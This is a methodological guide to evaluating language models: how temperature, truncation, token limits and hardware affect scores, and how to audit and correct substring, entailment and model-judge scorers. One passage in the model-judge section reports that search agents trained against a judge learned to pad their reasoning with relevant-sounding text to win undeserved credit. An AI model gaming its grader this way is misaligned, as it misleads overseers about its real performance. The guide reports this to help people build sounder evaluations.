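Temperature can change every word of a written answer, but it doesn't change how a masked model ranks the tokens for a single blank. The formula divides each logit by the temperature T before the softmax:

probability of token i = exp(logit of i / T) / sum of exp(logit / T) over the whole vocabulary

The table applies it to a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 4, 3 and 1.

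| Token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.879 | 0.705 | 0.547 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 0.119 | 0.259 | 0.331 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 0.002 | 0.035 | 0.122 | 3 |

A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top token, and a high one spreads it out. Dividing every logit by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so MRR and Hit@k for a single mask, computed directly from the model's probabilities, are the same at every positive temperature. If B is the correct token, for example, its reciprocal rank is 0.5 at all three temperatures, though its probability nearly triples between the first and the last. A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so most software uses greedy decoding instead.

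Rounding can still create ties if the evaluator ranks probabilities instead of logits. At T = 0.01, token C is exp(−300) times as probable as A. In 32-bit floating point, C's probability rounds to zero, so C ties with every token below it.

### When temperature does change a reciprocal rank

Many programs truncate the distribution by dropping unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-p, for example, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. If top-p runs after the temperature step, it keeps different tokens at different temperatures, as La Rosa (2026) explains in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*. With p = 0.95, it drops token C from the table at T = 0.5 and T = 1 but keeps it at T = 2. If C is correct, its reciprocal rank is therefore 0 at T = 0.5 and T = 1, and 1/3 at T = 2.

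Some evaluators can't see the logits, so they draw several answers and rank them by how often each appears. The probability that token C appears at least once in five draws is 1% at T = 0.5, 16% at T = 1 and 48% at T = 2. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) tested this kind of ranking by having models repeatedly choose travel destinations. In all six of its settings, the five most frequent destinations made up a smaller share of the answers as temperature rose. The top five were also most stable at low temperatures.

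Temperature can change which answer ranks first when answers span several tokens. Suppose a model fills two blanks from left to right. It gives "Los" a probability of 0.6 and "San" 0.4. After "Los" it gives "Angeles" 0.55 and "Alamos" 0.45, and after "San" it gives "Francisco" 0.9 and "Diego" 0.1. San Francisco leads Los Angeles by 0.36 to 0.33 at T = 1, but Los Angeles leads by 0.41 to 0.30 at T = 0.5. The lower temperature makes "Los" more likely at the first step, while "Francisco" was already so likely that its probability can rise only slightly at the second.

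Suppose an evaluator averages probabilities over three templates to choose between two tokens, and the logits are (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 4).

| Template | First token, T = 1 | First token, T = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.982 |
| 2 | 0.731 | 0.982 |
| 3 | 0.018 | 0.000 |
| Average | 0.493 | 0.655 |

The second token gets the rest of the probability, so it leads at T = 1 with 0.507, and the first token leads at T = 0.25. At a low temperature, each template gives nearly all its probability to its top token, so the first token leads because it ranks first in two of the three templates. At T = 1, the third template's large margin for the second token outweighs the other two templates' small margins for the first. If the second token is correct, lowering the temperature halves its reciprocal rank from 1 to 0.5, even though each template's own ranking stays the same. Averaging the logits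 or log probabilities instead keeps the second token in the lead at every temperature.

### What temperature does to a written answer

When a one-token answer is sampled, the expected substring score is the probability of the correct token. Suppose every question has the logits 4, 3 and 1, and the correct token ranks first on 60% of questions and second on the other 40%. Greedy decoding scores 60%. Sampling gets some of the first group wrong and some of the second group right, for an expected score of 53% at T = 1 and 46% at T = 2. If the second-ranked token were correct more often, the gains could cancel the losses.

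In longer answers, temperature also affects the choice of words. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) compared English and Czech texts that models wrote at temperatures 0 and 1. The vocabulary was at least as varied at temperature 1 as at 0 in every case except DeepSeek's Czech. But *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found no systematic effect of temperature on overall style. Temperature can still change a string-match score when the style stays the same, because the score depends on single words. A model may write "the Netherlands" in one sample and "Holland" in the next, and only one of them may be on the list of reference answers.

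*How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?* (2026) reports little change in answer length across temperatures. Answers written with retrieved documents grew from an average of 259.5 tokens at T = 0.1 to 268.9 at T = 0.9, about 4%. Without the documents, the average stayed between 150.9 and 152.1. Extra length is therefore unlikely to add much false credit in this temperature range.

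A repetition penalty, which lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared, can have a larger effect on wording. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) found that a mild penalty of 1.05 pushed one measure of vocabulary variety to more than four times the human average. Unlike temperature, the penalty changes the ranking of tokens, so it can also alter greedy output. It may also make a model less likely to repeat a name that belongs in its final answer.

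### When high temperature breaks the output

La Rosa tested thirteen open-weight models of 1.7 to 12 billion parameters on 50 questions each from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with numeric answers, and MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options. The models wrote out their reasoning in the reply, which was limited to 512 tokens on GSM8K and 1,024 on MMLU-Pro. Each model answered every question three times at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3.

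Six models lost 17 to 38 points on MMLU-Pro when the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, while the other seven lost at most 10. The table shows those six, followed by two of the other seven.

| Model | Accuracy at 0.7 | At 1.0 | At 1.3 | Hit the limit at 0.7 | Hit the limit at 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 38.0% | 10.0% | 11% | 86% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.0% | 33.3% | 3.3% | 10% | 92% |
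| Qwen3.5-9B | 61.3% | 59.3% | 32.7% | 29% | 43% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 46.7% | 36.0% | 27.3% | 0% | 38% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 39.3% | 40.7% | 22.0% | 47% | 68% |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.0% | 42.7% | 27.3% | 0% | 29% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 63.3% | 64.7% | 60.0% | 9% | 20% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.0% | 60.7% | 64.7% | 10% | 12% |

The six fragile models mostly failed by giving no answer rather than a wrong one. The share of MMLU-Pro replies that hit the limit or contained no answer the parser could read, excluding any that were correct, rose by 26 to 78 points, while the share that stated a wrong answer fell or stayed flat. A typical failure began as a sensible solution, lost coherence partway through and continued as random words until the limit.

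La Rosa had Claude Fable 5.1 label a sample of outputs with the model and temperature hidden. In the sample, all eight Llama-3.1 replies that hit the length limit at temperature 1.3 were incoherent, while all eight that hit it at 0.7 were sensible reasoning that was cut off.

The same breakdown was harder to see on GSM8K because, when the parser couldn't find the required final sentence, it took the last number in the reply. Incoherent text usually contains a number, so the parser recorded a wrong answer instead of a missing one. At 1.3, 51% of Llama-3.1's GSM8K replies hit the limit, yet the share with no readable answer rounded to 0%. On MMLU-Pro, where the parser needed a letter in parentheses, 81% of replies had no readable answer. Someone who saw only the parsed GSM8K answers would conclude that the model had become bad at arithmetic.

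Substring match could also go wrong in the other direction, though this is an inference that La Rosa didn't test. A scorer that accepts the reference number anywhere in the text has more chances to match as incoherent text gets longer. If the reference answer is "7" and the text contains five random two-digit numbers, there is a 67% chance that at least one of them contains a 7. Whole-word matching would prevent that, but a two-digit reference would still match at least one of twenty such numbers 20% of the time. Substring accuracy on numeric answers might therefore fall less than real accuracy and hide part of the breakdown. The risk is much smaller for names, since random text rarely contains "Charles Darwin".

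However, some of the extra matches would be valid. If a model reaches the correct answer, 26, and then becomes incoherent, substring match marks the reply correct, while a last-number rule probably marks it wrong.

Truncation prevented much of the accuracy loss. On MMLU-Pro at temperature 1.3, Llama-3.1 scored 7.0% with plain sampling, averaged over four levels of compression. It scored 16.0% with top-p and 39.5% with min-p, which drops every token less than 5% as probable as the top one. At 0.7 and 1.0, no truncation method clearly helped the robust models. A score reported at temperature 1.3 is therefore hard to interpret without the truncation settings, which can change it by 30 points.

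The test used only 50 MMLU-Pro questions, all from the business category, although a second set from all 14 categories gave similar results for the three models tested on it. Hermes-3 scored 42.7% at both 0.7 and 1.0 in another run, so its 10.7-point drop between those temperatures in the table appears to be noise. The collapse at 1.3 is much larger. The robust models can also lose accuracy at higher temperatures, as Gemma-3-12B did when La Rosa raised the temperature to 2.0 and its GSM8K score fell by 84 points.

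### Where temperature made little difference

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested 35 open-weight models on questions about supplied documents at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. Temperature zero gave the best overall accuracy in 54 of 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. The median accuracy gap between the best and worst temperatures was about 2 points on the shortest documents.

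Roig takes these results as an argument against always using zero, and points out that a higher temperature gave fewer invented answers in 48 of the 90 combinations. But three of the four settings were higher temperatures. If temperature had no effect, one of those three would come out best in about 75% of combinations, or 67 or 68 of them. So 48 is weak evidence for raising the temperature, and zero's 54 wins are well above the 22 or 23 expected by chance.

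The stronger argument against a temperature of zero is that greedy decoding can get stuck in a loop. On documents of about 128,000 tokens, 14.05% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies ran to the output limit at T = 0, compared with 2.05% at T = 1. Roig attributes this to repeated phrases that greedy decoding cannot escape. Temperatures well above 1 can also ruin the output, by producing random words.

*Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports the smallest effects. Four models answered 1,094 questions about obscure facts on which sources disagree, first at T = 0 and again at T = 1. Complete recall, which means giving every documented answer without adding a wrong one, changed by at most 0.46 points, and the ranking of the models stayed the same. A model judge scored the answers, so changing from one correct wording to another did not lower the score. A string scorer might have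 given less stable results on the same answers.

*Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect within the same range. Models had to write working simulation code for mechanical systems such as pendulums. The success rate of a version of Ministral 3 fell from 54% at T = 0 to 42% at T = 1. Two Gemma 4 models barely changed, and gpt-oss-20b with medium reasoning did better at higher temperatures.

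These studies differ partly in how many tokens have to be right. Suppose each sampled token has a 0.1% chance of being an error the model can't recover from. A 10-token answer would avoid such errors 99% of the time, a 400-token answer 67%, and a 1,000-token answer 37%. Pan and colleagues asked for at most three sentences, while one wrong parameter in a simulation could fail the whole task. In La Rosa's study, replies were about twice as long on MMLU-Pro as on GSM8K, and the fragile models generally lost more on MMLU-Pro.

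Output length doesn't fully explain the losses, because models differ on the same task. Hermes-3 and Llama-3.1-8B share a base model but had different later training, and Hermes-3 lost half as much on MMLU-Pro. Reasoning may help a model correct its mistakes, as the gpt-oss result suggests, but it also makes the output longer. The range of temperatures tested matters too. Roig, Pan and Gerstmayr all stopped at 1.0, and most of the losses La Rosa found came above it. For short factual answers at temperatures up to 1, an evaluator can reasonably expect a change of a point or two. For code, long solutions or higher temperatures, the only safe course is to test the specific model.

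### Output limits and stop rules

A reply that hits the token limit before reaching its answer can match the reference answer only by accident. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured this effect by running Qwen3-8B on all 1,319 GSM8K test questions with greedy decoding and changing only the maximum number of new tokens.

| Token limit | Accuracy | Replies that hit the limit |
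|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100.0% |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

Models that reason before replying need a higher token limit. With reasoning turned on and a limit of 256 tokens, the same model used all of them on reasoning, produced no reply and scored 8.4%.

A high limit can also cause problems, because a model that doesn't stop keeps adding text that can match by accident. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (Alimaskina, Rudas et al., 2026) studied Qwen3 models compressed to 2 bits per weight. Some outputs went into loops without reaching an answer. Others reached one and then kept checking and restating it, which the paper calls commitment failure. On GPQA-Diamond, raising the limit from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens improved the accuracy of the uncompressed 32-billion-parameter model, while the compressed version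 produced far more text with almost no gain. Substring matching over the whole output could still have raised the compressed model's score.

A stop rule ends generation when a chosen string appears, and a badly chosen string can cut the answer short. Ending at the first full stop turns "3.5" into "3" and "St. Louis" into "St". Generating a little too much and trimming the text afterwards is safer, because an evaluator can correct a trimming rule without running the model again.

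### Scoring several samples

At temperatures above zero, evaluators often draw several answers to each question. The way they combine them can matter more than the temperature. If each sample has an independent 30% chance of matching, five samples can give three very different scores:

| Rule | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Average over the five samples | 30% |
| At least three of the five match | 16% |
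| Any of the five matches | 83% |

The last figure is 1 − 0.7⁵. This score is called Pass@K, which *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines as the probability that at least one of K independent attempts succeeds. It suits tasks where the successful attempt can be identified, such as writing code that can be checked with tests. For a factual question, a user who gets five different answers usually can't tell which one is right.

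The score rises from 30% to 83% only if the model has the same 30% chance of answering each question correctly. If a model always gets 30% of the questions right and always misses the rest, the score stays at 30% however many samples it produces. Raising the temperature makes the samples more varied, so it can improve an any-of-five score while lowering the average accuracy per sample.

Counting a question as correct when any sample matches also increases false credit. If the scorer accepts 5% of wrong answers, and those errors are independent, a question the model always gets wrong still passes 23% of the time with five samples.

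### Why greedy runs can differ

Greedy decoding uses no randomness, but two runs of the same prompt can still produce different text. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In a bfloat16 example from Yuan and colleagues, adding 0.0016 to 0.0027 and then adding 1 gives about 1.0078, while adding 0.0016 to 1 and then adding 0.0027 gives exactly 1. The two results differ in the last stored digit.

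The order depends on the hardware and on how many requests the server handles together. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a server may return identical logits whenever it processes the same batch, but slightly different ones when a prompt shares its batch with other requests. Users usually can't see or control how their requests are batched.

When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, and "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. The two texts differed from that token onwards. Such splits are common. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026), a study of tool use in Polish, found identical raw output in only 100 of 180 pairs of greedy runs.

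The effect of hardware and batch size on average accuracy depends on the test. Yuan and colleagues ran four models under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. For one reasoning model in bfloat16, accuracy on AIME 2024, a maths competition, had a standard deviation of 9.15 points, or fewer than three of the 30 problems. The same model's standard deviation on a larger maths test was 1.04 points, and with 32-bit arithmetic the variation on AIME disappeared. In Roig's much larger test, scores on NVIDIA and AMD chips differed by less than 1 point for the seven models compared at temperature zero.

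Changing the software that runs the model can have a larger effect. Verma cites a 2026 survey by Pape and colleagues in which one reasoning model's GSM8K accuracy varied by 16.6 points across five inference programs. Rounding caused only part of the variation, because the programs also had different default settings.

Rounding can also change a masked model's token ranking, even though temperature does not. If the correct token is nearly tied for first place and rounding swaps the top two, the item's reciprocal rank changes by 0.5. Swaps further down the list change it much less, so on a large test MRR should vary little unless many items have a near-tie for first place.

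## How to choose, audit and report a scorer

The right scorer depends on the kind of answer and how much the evaluator can control the output. An evaluator who writes the prompt can ask the model to put its answer on a marked line, which prevents most of the false credit that substring match gives.

| Type of answer | Scorer that fits | Error to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Closed label (A to D, yes or no) | Exact match on a marked answer line | Format failures that count as wrong answers |
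| Number | Numeric comparison on a marked answer line | Units, percentages and rounding |
| Single name | Exact match on a marked line with a list of aliases, then a judge for the rest | Missing aliases |
| List | Item-by-item matching, with precision and recall | Extra guesses, and one item that matches two references |
| Free explanation | Model judge with a reference answer or a list of required points | Plausible but wrong answers that the judge accepts |
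| Single masked token | Rank by token number, reported as MRR and Hit@1 | Leading spaces and answers that span several tokens |

For closed labels, it helps to know why an answer failed. According to UK AISI, Inspect's `answer()` scorer records a separate reason when the required line is missing. If 15% of one model's replies lack the line and 1% of another's do, part of the gap between their scores comes from how often each model follows the format.

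For numbers, Inspect's `math()` scorer checks whether two expressions are mathematically equivalent, so it can compare a fraction with a decimal. The evaluator still has to decide how much rounding to allow.

List answers need one-to-one matching between the model's items and the reference items. Chad borders Libya, Sudan, the Central African Republic, Cameroon, Nigeria and Niger. If a model names all of them except Niger, character-level substring match still finds all six, because "Nigeria" contains "Niger". One-to-one matching finds five of six. It also lowers precision and F1 when a model adds wrong items. A model that names all six countries and adds Mali and Benin has a recall of 1, a precision of 6/8 and an F1 of 0.86.

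Plain substring match is reasonable for long, distinctive strings such as hidden flags, and for old outputs that can't be regenerated with a marked answer line. Whole-word matching is the safer default for English names. Token F1 is useful when a short answer can vary in wording and partial credit makes sense, but it lowers the scores of answers written as full sentences.

### Quiz rules and entailment

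*PEDANTS* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) adapts rules for accepting answers from the television show *Jeopardy!* and from NAQT, which runs quiz competitions. Its seven rules cover aliases, exact numbers and dates, missing detail, extra detail, equivalent meaning, irrelevant or inaccurate additions, and right answers missing from the reference list.

Two examples from PEDANTS show why word overlap isn't enough. "Joseph Biden" for "Joe Biden" and "2021" for "Jan 20, 2021" both have a token F1 of 0.5. Under the paper's rules, the first is correct because it is a known alias, and the second is wrong because the question asks for a date. PEDANTS therefore predicts the type of question and the rule that applies, and a small classifier combines these with the word overlap to decide whether the answer is correct.

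Human graders in the 2023 studies accepted a bare year in a similar case. Both policies are defensible, but they produce different scores, so an evaluator needs to choose one before grading starts.

PEDANTS took about a minute to score 10,000 answers on an ordinary processor, while GPT-4 took 140 minutes and cost about $120 at the time. But PEDANTS has a small vocabulary and can fail to match "chilly" with "cold".

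Entailment models, also called natural language inference models, recognise more paraphrases and use a fraction of the computing power of a large judge. In November 2025, Balamurali and Cheng tested a combination of entailment and substring match that practically tied with GPT-4o, while token F1 agreed with people on only 28.5% of the same long answers. The combination needs some labelled answers to set its two weights, and it can still miss answers that are only partly right.

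### What model judges add, and how they fail

Model judges recognise paraphrases, other date formats and unfamiliar aliases without a rule for each. Recent judges can also accept fewer wrong answers and reject fewer correct ones than substring match, as they did in the 2026 regrading of EVOUNA answers. For free-form explanations, they are often the only practical automatic scorer.

Language models vary a lot in quality as judges. In Balamurali and Cheng's test, Llama-3.1-8B agreed with people on 56% of answers, and its verdicts barely correlated with theirs. GPT-4 was much better overall, but Li and colleagues found that it sometimes accepted "2018" for "March 25, 2018". Rewording the judge's instructions can change its verdicts, so the prompt is part of the scorer.

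A high agreement rate can hide a poor judge. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, a judge that accepts everything agrees with people 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The judge that accepts everything has a kappa of 0. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (June 2026) reported both measures for 21 judges that chose the better of two responses.

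| Benchmark | Raw agreement | Kappa | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 79% to 85% | 0.38 to 0.51 | 39 points |
| JudgeBench | 65% to 96% | 0.27 to 0.88 | 24 points |
| RewardBench | 83% to 96% | 0.62 to 0.90 | 10 points |

The gap between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench overstates the effect of chance. Norman and colleagues put chance agreement at about a third, so 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.77. The reported kappas are much lower, probably because the raw agreement excludes comparisons that people called a tie. RewardBench has no ties, so it shows the effect of chance more clearly.

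Agreement between string scorers and people should also be corrected for chance. Substring match agreed with human judgments on 80.3% of ChatGPT-3.5's answers in EVOUNA, which works out to a kappa of 0.58. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.90 between two people on a sample of the same answers.

Consistency doesn't prove that a judge is right either. In Norman and colleagues' study, Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts when it judged the same pairs again, but favoured one position in the pair about 69% of the time. Grading a single answer against a reference avoids this position bias, but a judge can still repeat the same mistake every time.

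Model judges are most at risk of being misled when a model trains against them. *Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-Grained Search Agent Supervision* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies how to give a search agent partial credit for finding the right people, places and other entities even when its final answer is wrong. In preliminary experiments with a model judge, the agent learned to pad its reasoning with relevant-sounding phrases, and the judge gave it credit for entities it hadn't found.

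The researchers switched to exact string matching, a kind of substring test that gave credit only if an entity's full name appeared in the agent's reasoning. It worked because the entities were short, unambiguous strings and a wrong answer could earn at most 0.3, while a right one earned 1. A model judge still graded the final answers. MASKSEARCH had made the opposite change, from word recall to a judge, after its model learned to pad answers, so both kinds of scorer can be gamed.

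### How to audit a scorer

In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) reviewed papers on uncertainty in text generation and found 61 that scored correctness automatically. Only 14 of them compared the scorer with human judgements. Ilia and Aziz call it a gamble to reuse a published scorer in a different setting. In their tests, changing only the cutoff of a word-overlap score turned a good scorer into a mediocre one.

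An audit takes six steps:

1. Write the grading rules. Say how much detail a date needs, and what happens to a right answer with a false claim attached.
2. For each model, split the outputs into those the scorer passed and those it failed. Draw a random sample from each pile.
3. Shuffle the samples and hide both the model's name and the scorer's verdict. Show graders the question, the reference answers and the output.
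4. Have two people grade at least part of the sample, report their kappa, and settle disagreements by a rule chosen in advance.
5. Estimate the error rates and their intervals, with each pile weighted by its real size.
6. Read the errors. If they lead to a change in the scorer, audit the new version on fresh outputs.

Hiding the judge's verdict from graders matters because they tend to agree with a verdict they can see. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which checks whether recommended items exist in a catalogue, acknowledges that its grading form showed the judge's verdict. This may have made the judge look more accurate than it was.

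Suppose a model gives 2,000 answers and the scorer passes 1,200 of them. Graders check 100 of the passed answers and find 94 right, and check 100 of the failed answers and find 35 right.

true accuracy = 0.6 × 0.94 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.704

The scorer reported 60% accuracy, about ten points below the true figure of 70.4%. Right answers that the scorer accepted make up 56.4% of all answers, so its hit rate, the share of right answers it accepts, is 0.564 / 0.704 = 0.80. (This hit rate is unrelated to Hit@k.) Wrong answers that it accepted make up 3.6% of all answers, so its false-credit rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts, is 0.036 / 0.296 = 0.12.

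The hit rate and false-credit rate need to be weighted because the failed pile makes up half of the sample but only 40% of the outputs. Without weighting, the 200 graded answers give an incorrect hit rate of 94/129, or 0.73, and an incorrect false-credit rate of 6/71, or 0.08. The correction formula below would then put the model's accuracy at 80% instead of 70.4%.

### How many answers to grade

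To estimate a rate r with a 95% interval of plus or minus w, the evaluator needs about 3.84 × r × (1 − r) / w² graded answers. The table applies this formula to one pile from one model.

| Share of the pile that is right (or wrong) | ±10 points | ±5 points | ±3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97 | 385 | 1,068 |
| 20% | 62 | 246 | 683 |
| 10% | 35 | 139 | 385 |

The formula is unreliable when the sample contains only a few errors. A Wilson interval, available in most statistics packages, works better. For the 6 errors among 100 passed answers, it runs from about 3% to 12%. If graders find no errors in 100 answers, the true error rate could still be about 3%.

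The standard error of the estimated accuracy combines the uncertainty from both piles, each weighted by its share of the outputs:

√(0.6² × 0.94 × 0.06 / 100 + 0.4² × 0.35 × 0.65 / 100) = 0.024

The 95% interval is therefore 70.4% plus or minus 4.7 points. Grading 200 randomly chosen answers without using the scorer would give plus or minus 6.3 points. These intervals account for error from sampling the outputs but not from the choice of questions, which adds little uncertainty here.

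One hundred answers per pile is a reasonable start. Ilia and Aziz annotated 100 answers for each combination of dataset and model, and found that enough to tell good scorers from bad ones. Li and colleagues paid annotators $15 an hour and expected them to grade 300 short answers in that time. At that rate, grading 200 answers per model would take one person 40 minutes and cost $10, or more if the annotator had to look up facts.

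### How to correct a score

The weighted average applies to the outputs from which the sample came. If the same model later answers a harder set of questions, the failed pile will probably contain a smaller share of right answers, so the old average no longer applies. The hit rate and false-credit rate may carry over, and the evaluator can then use them to correct the new score:

true accuracy = (observed score − false-credit rate) / (hit rate − false-credit rate)

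This is the Rogan–Gladen formula, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee and colleagues show that it stays unbiased when the share of right answers changes, as long as the two rates stay the same. It also requires a scorer that accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, an assumption *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states.

For ChatGPT-3.5 on EVOUNA's Natural Questions, substring match has a hit rate of 0.762 and a false-credit rate of 0.085. The observed score was 57.9%:

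(0.579 − 0.085) / (0.762 − 0.085) = 0.730

That necessarily returns the human score of 73.0%, because the rates came from the same answers. Applying the same rates to Bing Chat's observed 65.4% gives (0.654 − 0.085) / 0.677, or 84.0%, whereas human graders gave Bing Chat 79.9%. Substring match accepted about 80% of Bing Chat's right answers, so a correction based on a hit rate of 76% adds too much.

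Using the same rates for both models also distorts the comparison between them. Bing Chat leads by 6.9 points in the human grading and by 7.5 points in the raw scores. The shared correction divides the raw gap by 0.677, which widens it to 11.1 points, so the uncorrected gap is more accurate. The evaluator has to measure the rates separately for each model.

With a weaker scorer, correcting with shared rates can put the wrong model ahead. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions. Gemma was actually 4.8 points ahead. The raw verdicts of two judges put it 12 to 13 points behind, and correction with shared rates put it 33 points behind under one judge and 22 under the other. The confidence intervals excluded zero, so the wrong result appeared statistically significant.

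Using separate rates removed the false certainty, but with one judge the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points. That judge's hit rate on Gemma's answers exceeded its false-credit rate by only 0.09, so it could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. Dividing by such a small number magnifies every error. Fiedler got the right winner with a method that starts from the human grades for each model and uses the judge only to adjust them, but the method overstated Gemma's lead. When the two rates are that close, the evaluator should find a better scorer or rely on human grades.

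The interval for a corrected score has to include the uncertainty in both rates. In Lee and colleagues' approximation, the variance is:

[S(1 − S) / n + (1 − A)² × F(1 − F) / w + A² × H(1 − H) / r] / (H − F)²

S is the observed score on n outputs, A the corrected accuracy, H the hit rate measured on r right answers, and F the false-credit rate measured on w wrong ones. If ChatGPT-3.5's hit and false-credit rates had been measured on 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the 95% interval for its corrected accuracy would be 73.0% plus or minus 9.6 points. Grading 161 right and 39 wrong answers instead would reduce the margin to 8.3 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the hit rate.

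Having people grade 200 randomly chosen ChatGPT-3.5 answers would estimate its accuracy to within plus or minus 6.2 points, without any correction. Lee and colleagues' results imply that a scorer equally good at accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones must be right at least 85% of the time before the correction can beat human grading. At 90%, the correction beats human grading when the true accuracy is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two responses, reached this standard. GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

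A bootstrap is an alternative to the formula. The evaluator redraws the outputs and the graded answers at random thousands of times, repeats the correction each time, and takes the range of the middle 95% of results. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this for GPT-5.4's verdicts on whether pairs of review comments were similar. The correction used GPT-5.4's accuracy rates on 164 labelled pairs, where it judged 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs correctly. The study redrew whole papers instead of single pairs because pairs from the same paper aren't independent. For the same reason, an evaluator with several outputs per question should redraw whole questions instead of single outputs.

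Very small audits can produce impossible results. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one of the rates for the MovieLens catalogue was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected scores fell below zero. The study kept the raw scores as its main result.

### What to report

For substring match or another answer scorer:

- The text searched, the normalisation, the matching rule (characters or whole words, one direction or both, any or all references) and the alias list.
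- The prompts, the number of templates, the decoding settings and the token limit, with the share of replies that hit the limit or gave no readable answer.
- The number of questions and an interval for each raw score and each difference between models.
- The average answer length for each model, and whether anyone trained a model or chose a prompt using this scorer.
- The audit for each model: how many outputs from each pile, who graded them, what they could see, and both error rates with intervals.
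- The raw score next to any corrected one, with the correction method.
- For a model judge, its exact version, prompt and settings, and its kappa with human graders.

For MRR:

- The cutoff k, the score for a miss and the rule for ties.
- The candidate list, the treatment of case and spaces, and the rule for several correct answers.
- The number of items scored and the number excluded because the answer didn't fit in one token.
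- Hit@1 and Hit@k from the same rankings, so readers can check that the scores are compatible.
- The random and frequency baselines, and the results for each template.

### The checklist applied to a results paragraph

This paragraph is invented, but many real ones omit the same details:

> Model X reaches 71.3% accuracy on 1,000 trivia questions, ahead of Model Y at 68.9%, which shows that X has stronger factual knowledge. On 200 cloze prompts, our fine-tuned encoder improves MRR from 0.55 to 0.62.

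"Accuracy" could mean exact match, substring match or a judge's verdicts. Even with a perfect scorer, the 2.4-point lead has a 95% interval of about plus or minus 4 points if the two models' results are treated as independent. Comparing the models question by question could narrow the interval, but the paragraph doesn't give the data for that comparison.

An audit could reverse the order. Suppose graders check 100 passed and 100 failed outputs from each model. For both models, 99 of the passed outputs are right, but so are 43 of X's failed outputs and 55 of Y's. The estimated accuracies are 82.9% for X and 85.3% for Y. Y's lead is 2.4 points, with an interval of plus or minus 4.5 points from the audit alone, so the data wouldn't support a claim that either model knows more.

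The MRR gain of 0.07 is equal to moving 28 of the 200 correct tokens from second place to first. That could be useful, but the paragraph gives neither the candidate list nor a frequency baseline. If there were only four candidates, random guessing would score 0.52, and the original encoder was barely better than chance. If one answer is correct for 60% of the prompts, a program can score at least 0.60 by always ranking that answer first, without reading the prompts. In that case, the fine-tuned encoder may have learned little more than which answer is most common.
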